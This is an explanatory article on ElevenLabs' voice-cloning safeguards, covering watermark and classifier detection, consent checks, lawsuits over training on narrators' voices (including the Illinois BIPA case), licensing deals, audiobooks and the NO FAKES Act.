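Recordings in circulation have usually been modified, which is why the classifier gave 84% for one copy of the fake Biden call and 2% for another. A more serious limitation is that the classifier now only works with audio from ElevenLabs' older text-to-speech models, according to the company's help site, so a negative result doesn't show whether a newer model made the clip.

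A watermark avoids some of this guesswork. The software hides a pattern at frequencies masked by louder parts of the recording, so listeners can't hear it but a program designed to detect it can find it. Fletcher, in *Detecting audio generated by ElevenLabs with SynthID*, writes for the company that the pattern survives trimming, changes of speed and conversion to other file types. He reports a "high detection rate with a low false positive rate" in ElevenLabs' own tests, but gives no numbers and does not mention telephone lines, which would matter for a call like the one in New Hampshire.

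ElevenLabs introduced the watermark in phases, starting with free users' text-to-speech. Sood (2026), in *As AI voices get harder to spot, ElevenLabs adopts Google's SynthID*, reported the launch on June 26. Cloning has required a paid plan since 2023, so the first phase mostly covered ready-made voices and left out the clones that worry people most. The company planned to extend the watermark to all subscriptions and audio products during July, but in August ElevenLabs' *Is my audio being watermarked right now?* still described coverage as free users' speech plus selected paid features. No ElevenLabs audio from before June 2026 carries the watermark, and audio that customers make on the platform with other companies' models generally doesn't either.

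A positive result from a watermark detector is strong evidence that a clip is synthetic, but because of these gaps, a negative result is hardly any evidence that it is real. Suppose that 100 fake clips are circulating, that 40 of them come from ElevenLabs, and that 30 of those 40 carry the watermark. A detector that never makes a mistake will flag those 30 and find no watermark in the other 70, of which 10 come from ElevenLabs and 60 from other software.

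The Audio Detector is meant to narrow the gap by running the classifier whenever it finds no watermark, according to ElevenLabs' *Audio detector*. If the ten unmarked clips in the example were unmodified and came from older models, the classifier would catch about eight of them, leaving 62 clips in the example undetected. The Audio Detector is free but requires an ElevenLabs account, while anyone can use the standalone classifier without signing in.

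According to ElevenLabs' *How can I check whether a piece of audio was generated*, Google's checking tools can't yet read ElevenLabs' watermarks. ElevenLabs also says the Audio Detector can't read the SynthID watermarks in audio from Google, NVIDIA or OpenAI. Someone with a suspicious clip may therefore have to try several companies' tools, even when those companies use the same watermarking technology.

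ElevenLabs also attaches signed metadata under C2PA, an industry standard for recording where a file came from. The metadata can carry more information than a simple match, but it is separate from the sound and can be stripped from the file. Fletcher calls the two methods complementary and notes that more and more jurisdictions require companies to mark synthetic content in a machine-readable form.

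The European Union's AI Act places such a duty on providers of systems that generate synthetic audio. The act as adopted in 2024 set August 2, 2026 as the starting date, but the European Commission later proposed more time for systems already on the market. ElevenLabs' July target for full coverage would have met the original date, but Fletcher does not mention the act.

### OpenAI's more restricted release

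OpenAI was more cautious with the same technology. In March 2024 it announced Voice Engine, a model that could clone a voice from a 15-second sample, but gave access only to a small group of partners because of the risk of misuse. It also urged banks to stop using voice checks to protect accounts. By then, ElevenLabs had been selling voice cloning to the public for more than a year.

Withholding a voice-cloning tool protects people who never agreed to bear its risks. The person whose voice a scammer copies is usually not a customer, gains nothing from the product and can't undo the damage by closing an account. A delay also gives banks and the public time to stop treating a familiar voice as proof of identity.

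ElevenLabs can reply that its product has many good uses. In an interview that Fortune carried in January 2024, Staniszewski said that 99% of the uses the company saw were "in a positive realm", but he didn't explain how it had counted them. As ElevenLabs argued when it launched the classifier, a company that runs the software on its own computers can also block content and ban customers, which nobody can do once a model is free to download. One company's restraint also achieves less when others sell a substitute. The two outside tests covered seven competing products in total, and most of these either protected politicians less well than ElevenLabs did or protected private people no better.

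These are good arguments for selling voice cloning, but they don't justify selling it without checking consent. OpenAI now sells it with such a check. According to its current documentation, only eligible customers can clone a voice from a recording, and they must apply through its sales team. The speaker has to record a set sentence giving consent, and the voice in the sample must match that recording. Each organization can make at most 20 such voices. Any developer customer can create a voice from a written description, but OpenAI tells them not to ask for an imitation of a named person.

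The important difference between OpenAI's check and Voice CAPTCHA is that OpenAI requires a consent recording for every clone of a real voice. OpenAI's check is not necessarily harder to defeat. Its consent sentence is the same every time, whereas ElevenLabs generates a new text, and Consumer Reports got past Descript's spoken statement.

### Safety partnerships and the 2026 elections

ElevenLabs used to group its safety work under moderation, accountability and provenance. It now uses the headings prevent, detect, enforce and inform. The company says it tests its models for possible abuse before release, and concedes that its safeguards will sometimes block honest users and miss malicious ones.

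In July 2024 ElevenLabs gave Reality Defender, a company that sells deepfake detection, access to its models and data. Reality Defender later reported that it had added more than 295 hours of synthetic speech to its training material, and that ElevenLabs' audio made up about 20% of the total, according to Biometric Update. The added audio should help the detector recognize ElevenLabs' voices, but these figures don't measure how many more fakes it catches. In February 2026 ElevenLabs announced a partnership with the British government's AI Security Institute on voice AI safety research.

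For the 2026 elections, the company mostly extended its existing measures, including No-Go Voices. In the United States, it joined California's task force on technology-enabled fraud. Its most ambitious plans were in Brazil, which voted in October. ElevenLabs signed its first agreement with a national electoral authority, the Superior Electoral Court, to supply speech software for the court's voter information service so that citizens could ask for official information aloud. This is useful for people who have trouble reading.

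ElevenLabs also agreed to train members of Comprova, a coalition of 42 Brazilian media organizations that checks suspicious content, to use the AI Speech Classifier and other detection tools. The post announcing this describes the classifier as a way for anyone to check whether a clip came from ElevenLabs, but omits the warning on the company's help site that it only works with older models. Journalists who don't know about this limit could easily judge a fake made with a newer model to be genuine.

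## Consent and payment for voices, 2024 to 2026

No-Go Voices and Voice CAPTCHA check recordings that customers upload, not the speech that ElevenLabs itself used to build its models and ready-made voices. In August 2024 two audiobook narrators accused the company of taking their speech for that purpose.

### The lawsuit over "Bella" and "Adam"

Karissa Vacker and Mark Boyett sued ElevenLabs in federal court in Delaware over two of its stock voices, "Bella" and "Adam". They said the company had made the voices by training on their audiobook narrations without asking or paying them. They also accused it of profiting by letting customers use the voices for free, as Pappas reported in *Actors Say AI Co. ElevenLabs Cloned Their Voices* (2024).

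Vacker and Boyett's claim was more specific than a general objection to training on audiobooks. They said that customers could hear their timbre, accent, pacing and mannerisms in the finished product. Training on audiobooks does not have to produce that result, because a network can learn from thousands of narrators without reproducing any one of them. Anyone can compare a stock voice with an audiobook, but a resemblance would not prove copying, because plenty of narrators sound alike.

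The two sides settled on confidential terms in August 2025, according to the *Complaint* (2026) that the Chicago law firm Loevy & Loevy filed in a later case against ElevenLabs. No court decided whether the voices were copies, and outsiders don't know whether the company paid anything.

A ruling the previous month in a case against the voice company Lovo gives some idea of how such claims might fare. Lovo employees had hired the voice actors Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage through the freelancing site Fiverr, and the actors said Lovo then sold clones of their voices. Loeb & Loeb's *Lehrman v. Lovo Inc* (2025) reports that the judge let their claims for breach of contract and violation of the right of publicity (control over commercial use of one's identity) proceed, but dismissed the federal trademark claims and most of the copyright claims. Narrators need the publicity claim more than most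 performers do, because publishers usually own the copyright in an audiobook.

### The Illinois case

On May 11, 2026, seven Illinois journalists and narrators filed a proposed class action, Amer v. Eleven Labs, in federal court in Chicago. The plaintiffs include the podcast creator Robin Amer, the television journalist Carol Marin, and Lindsey Dorcus, who has narrated more than 200 audiobooks. Members of the group sued eight other companies the same week, including Google, Amazon, Apple and Microsoft, according to *Tech giants sued over 'stealing' voices of well-known journalists, voice actors* (Meisel, 2026).

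The plaintiffs' main claim is based on the Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA) and does not depend on whether any ElevenLabs voice sounds like them. Before a company collects someone's voiceprint, BIPA requires it to tell that person in writing what the voiceprint is for and how long the company will keep it, and to get a written release. The company must also publish a policy for destroying the data. The plaintiffs say that ElevenLabs did none of this for the people whose public recordings it used.

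BIPA sets damages of $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one, or the actual loss if that is higher. Since a 2024 amendment, repeated collection of the same data from the same person counts as one violation. But the plaintiffs want separate awards under five parts of the act, which would bring the total to between $5,000 and $25,000 per person. ElevenLabs would owe $5 million to $25 million if the class had 1,000 people, and $50 million to $250 million if it had 10,000.

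ElevenLabs could probably afford that. The plaintiffs also want the court to make the company name the sources of its training data, and either destroy its speech models or retrain them without the disputed recordings. Complying with such an order would be much harder for ElevenLabs.

BIPA also has a tactical advantage over copyright. According to the ABA Journal's *Musicians in this state are suing AI companies under biometric privacy law*, Northwestern University law professor Matthew Kugler said similar claims by musicians are novel and could let plaintiffs avoid the fair use defense. AI companies rely heavily on this defense, which permits some unlicensed copying of protected works. It does not apply to a claim that a company took a voiceprint without a release.

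Most earlier BIPA cases involved employers that scanned workers' fingerprints. Meisel reports that the first settlement over voiceprints came in early 2023, when Whole Foods paid $300,000 in a case brought by 330 warehouse employees, or about $900 each before any fees. Those employees said the company used the voiceprints to verify their identities. ElevenLabs was not trying to verify anyone's identity when it trained a speech model, which makes the new case harder to win.

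### Did ElevenLabs use the recordings?

The plaintiffs cannot yet show that ElevenLabs trained on their recordings. Their lawyers allege it "on information and belief", a formula for facts that a party believes but can't prove at the outset, and argue that only ElevenLabs has the relevant records. They reason mainly that a model that speaks more than 70 languages well must have learned from a great deal of long, clear speech by single speakers, that the plaintiffs' broadcasts and audiobooks fit that description and were publicly available before ElevenLabs launched, and that the company has never disclosed its sources.

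All this makes it possible that ElevenLabs used the recordings, but the same could be said of a great many other people's recordings. A company also doesn't need commercial audiobooks to build a cloning model. Microsoft, for example, trained VALL-E on volunteers' readings of public-domain books.

The lawyers' other arguments are weaker. They rely on the allegations in Vacker's case, which no court tested. They also treat the safeguards that ElevenLabs added soon after its launch as a sign that it knew it lacked consent for its training data. But the company added those safeguards because 4chan users had cloned celebrities' voices, and the main one was a payment requirement.

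ElevenLabs' secrecy is the best reason to let the case continue. If courts dismissed every suit in which speakers couldn't prove in advance that their voices were used, a company could escape BIPA by never revealing what it trained on. But a rule that let anyone with a podcast sue every AI developer and demand all its files would be just as hard to defend. A judge could start with a narrow order to search the training data for these seven people's voices, which would cost little if ElevenLabs kept reasonable records.

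### Does a trained model hold a voiceprint?

Even if ElevenLabs used the recordings, the BIPA claim fails unless the company took voiceprints from them. BIPA covers voiceprints but does not define the term, as Blank Rome's *Analyzing BIPA's Newest Class Action Trend* notes. According to Barnes & Thornburg's *The Voiceprint You Didn't Mean to Create*, a plain recording is not a voiceprint, because a voiceprint involves analyzing vocal characteristics to identify or distinguish a speaker.

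The answer may depend on the stage of training. If the software first converted each narrator's clips into a list of numbers, as Google's speaker encoder does, that list is very close to a voiceprint. The finished model is a harder case because its weights reflect all the speakers in the training data at once, and it is far from clear that anyone could use them to identify one narrator. The plaintiffs' lawyers, who can't see inside the models, list four forms the speaker information might take and argue that BIPA covers them all.

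They also quote an ElevenLabs privacy notice that says its technology analyzes speech "to formulate a distinct voice model of your vocal traits". However, the notice is addressed to users and doesn't establish that training involves similar processing, although that is plausible.

A ruling against Meta in June 2026 helps the plaintiffs somewhat. In Delgado v. Meta, a Facebook user from Illinois said Meta had collected her voiceprint through audio features on Facebook and Messenger. Meta replied that BIPA does not cover "mere voice recordings" and that it had never used hers to identify her. Judge Susan Illston refused to end the case. There was a factual dispute over whether Meta's voice-processing systems and account data could identify users by their voices, according to Dinzeo (2026), in *Meta loses bid to end Illinois voiceprint suit over Facebook, Messenger audio*.

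So a defendant may have to go to trial even if it never identified anyone. But Meta had accounts it could match to the voices, while ElevenLabs had none for a narrator whose audiobook it may have downloaded. The Amer plaintiffs reply that podcast and audiobook platforms displayed their names next to the recordings.

None of the nine companies answered Meisel's request for comment in May. By August the defendants were arguing that the plaintiffs had not shown that their recordings were used, according to The American Bazaar's *Apple, Meta, and 7 tech giants face lawsuit over AI voice training* (2026). The nine cases were then before seven judges, and Apple had asked for one judge to take them all.

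Google and Meta asked for dismissal in late July. Google said that it trains on licensed YouTube content and that nothing in the complaint shows it extracting voiceprints (Drecksler, 2026, *Google and Meta move to dismiss voice actors' AI training suits*). Meta's request went to Judge Steven Seeger, who was also assigned the ElevenLabs case when ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act Litigation v. AI companies* listed the assignments, so his decision on Meta would be a good early indication of how he might rule on ElevenLabs. The allegations in all nine cases were still unproven on October 20, 2026, according to Yelovets's *When a voice becomes data*.

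### What ElevenLabs licenses

ElevenLabs has been much more open about the sources of its music and sound effects than about those of its speech models. It developed its sound-effects generator, released in 2024, with licensed audio from the stock-media company Shutterstock. When it launched Eleven Music in August 2025, it said it had trained the model on licensed data and announced deals with Merlin, which negotiates for independent record labels, and the music publisher Kobalt. Loevy & Loevy found no comparable statement about the speech models and no public document that identifies the speech they were trained on.

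The contrast does not prove that ElevenLabs lacked permission, though it looks bad for the company, which could have licensed speech and kept the contracts private. The music industry is also better placed than narrators to insist on a license. The major record labels sued two AI music companies in June 2024, whereas most narrators work alone and have no way to find out whether a company used their recordings.

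People can also earn money from ElevenLabs by sharing a Professional Voice Clone, which requires a Voice CAPTCHA. They list the clone in the Voice Library and are paid when other customers use it. ElevenLabs says it has paid out millions of dollars this way. The payments are for the use of a recognizable clone and do not compensate speakers whose recordings only helped train the underlying model.

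Contributors may also find it hard to withdraw completely. According to Loevy & Loevy, the company's terms give it permanent, free use of any model built from contributors' voice data, even after the data is gone.

ElevenLabs negotiates individually for famous voices. In July 2024 it added the voices of Judy Garland, James Dean, Burt Reynolds and Laurence Olivier to its Reader app, which reads users' articles and books aloud, under agreements with the actors' estates. It did not publish the fees. The Iconic Marketplace, which opened in November 2025, lets businesses request a celebrity's voice for commercial work, and the celebrity or estate must approve the use before ElevenLabs generates any audio. Michael Caine, Matthew McConaughey and the estates of Maya Angelou and Alan Turing joined. McConaughey is also an investor in ElevenLabs. No recording of Turing is known to survive, so the "Turing"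 voice can't be a clone in the usual sense, and the estate licensed something closer to his name.

The Amer plaintiffs cite the marketplace as proof that ElevenLabs knows how to get consent and chose not to ask working narrators. That is a fair criticism of the company's priorities. But their lawyers go too far when they infer that ElevenLabs must be able to identify particular speakers inside its general models. Running the marketplace only requires a separate clone of each celebrity's voice and a record of who approved what.

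### Darth Vader in Fortnite

A license from an estate can leave other people's claims unresolved. In May 2025, Epic Games added a Darth Vader character to its game Fortnite who could talk with players. A Google language model generated his replies, and ElevenLabs' software voiced them as James Earl Jones, who had died in September 2024. Jones's family had agreed to this use of his voice.

Within days, the American performers' union SAG-AFTRA filed an unfair labor practice charge against Llama Productions, an Epic subsidiary, alleging that the company had replaced performers' work with AI without giving the union notice or a chance to bargain. Other actors had imitated Jones's Vader in video games for years, and the family could not consent on their behalf. The union did not dispute the family's right to license the voice, and said it supported members and estates who wanted to control their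 replicas.

The charge was against the employer, so ElevenLabs was not a party. A tool supplier can have the permission it needs to use a voice while its customer is in a dispute over the jobs that the voice replaces. In July 2025 union members ratified a new video game contract that requires consent and disclosure when companies make digital replicas of performers.

### Audiobooks

Narrators face the most direct competition in audiobooks. A human narrator costs $250 to $400 per finished hour, according to Loevy & Loevy, while ElevenLabs' Pro plan costs $99 a month and can produce a whole book in several hours. A ten-hour book would therefore cost $2,500 to $4,000 with a narrator and perhaps $99 with the software. The real gap is somewhat smaller because someone still has to listen to the whole book and correct mispronounced names and misplaced emphasis.

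ElevenLabs also helps authors sell AI-narrated audiobooks in its own app through ElevenReader Publishing. Spotify has accepted audiobooks made with ElevenLabs since February 2025, with a label telling listeners that the narration is synthetic. According to Loevy & Loevy, authors receive a 60% royalty on direct sales.

Many of these books would never have had a narrator, since few self-published authors can risk several thousand dollars on an audio edition. For those titles, the software gives listeners a new audiobook without taking work from a narrator. But publishers that used to hire narrators can also switch to the software, and those narrators would lose work even if ElevenLabs had licensed all of its training data. A win in the Illinois case could bring narrators damages and perhaps some control over their recordings, but it would not restore the old price of narration.

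### Voices for people who cannot speak

Through its Impact Program, ElevenLabs gives free access to voice cloning to people who have lost their speech or are losing it, for example to amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that gradually paralyzes the muscles. Jennifer Wexton used a clone of her own voice to address the US House of Representatives.

Patients who still speak clearly can record new audio for a voice clone. For the others, ElevenLabs builds the clone from old voicemails, home videos or speeches that they or their relatives find. The patient then types a sentence, often with a device that tracks eye movements, and the clone reads it aloud. Older voice-banking services commonly asked people to record hundreds of set sentences, so those who were diagnosed late or put off the task could lose their clear speech before they finished. Software that needs only a few minutes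 of existing audio helps these patients greatly, but it also makes impersonation easy.

In March 2026 ElevenLabs pledged to provide one million voices, an ambitious target. Only about 30,000 Americans have ALS, so the company would have to reach people in many countries and with other conditions, such as stroke and throat cancer. Besides a free license, patients need a suitable device, someone to set it up, and usable recordings in a language the software handles well, all of which are probably harder to provide.

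### The NO FAKES Act

No U.S. federal law gives people a general right to control digital copies of their voices. The NO FAKES Act, which members of both parties reintroduced in Congress in April 2025, would create that right for private individuals as well as celebrities, and heirs could hold it after a person's death. Anyone who knowingly published an unauthorized replica could be liable, and online platforms would have to remove replicas after a valid complaint.

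The bill is narrower for companies that make cloning tools. It targets products that are primarily designed to produce replicas of specifically identified people without their authorization, have little other commercial use, or are marketed for that purpose. A service that sold an unlicensed imitation of one singer would clearly qualify, but ElevenLabs probably would not, because its general-purpose software has many legitimate uses. The bill also does not require companies to verify a speaker's consent before cloning, so ElevenLabs could presumably keep accepting a customer's declaration for an Instant Voice Clone. The bill would not settle whether a company may train on a narrator's recordings, because it regulates only replicas.

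Critics think the bill would restrict too much speech. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argues that platforms would remove lawful parody and commentary to avoid liability, and that the rules on tools could discourage useful software. The bill has exceptions for news, satire and similar uses, but a platform that has to act quickly on a complaint has little reason to check whether one applies. This objection is serious for the takedown rules but much weaker against a requirement that toolmakers verify consent, since people could still parody a politician by doing the impression themselves.

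The current Congress ends in early January 2027. If the bill has not become law by then, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.
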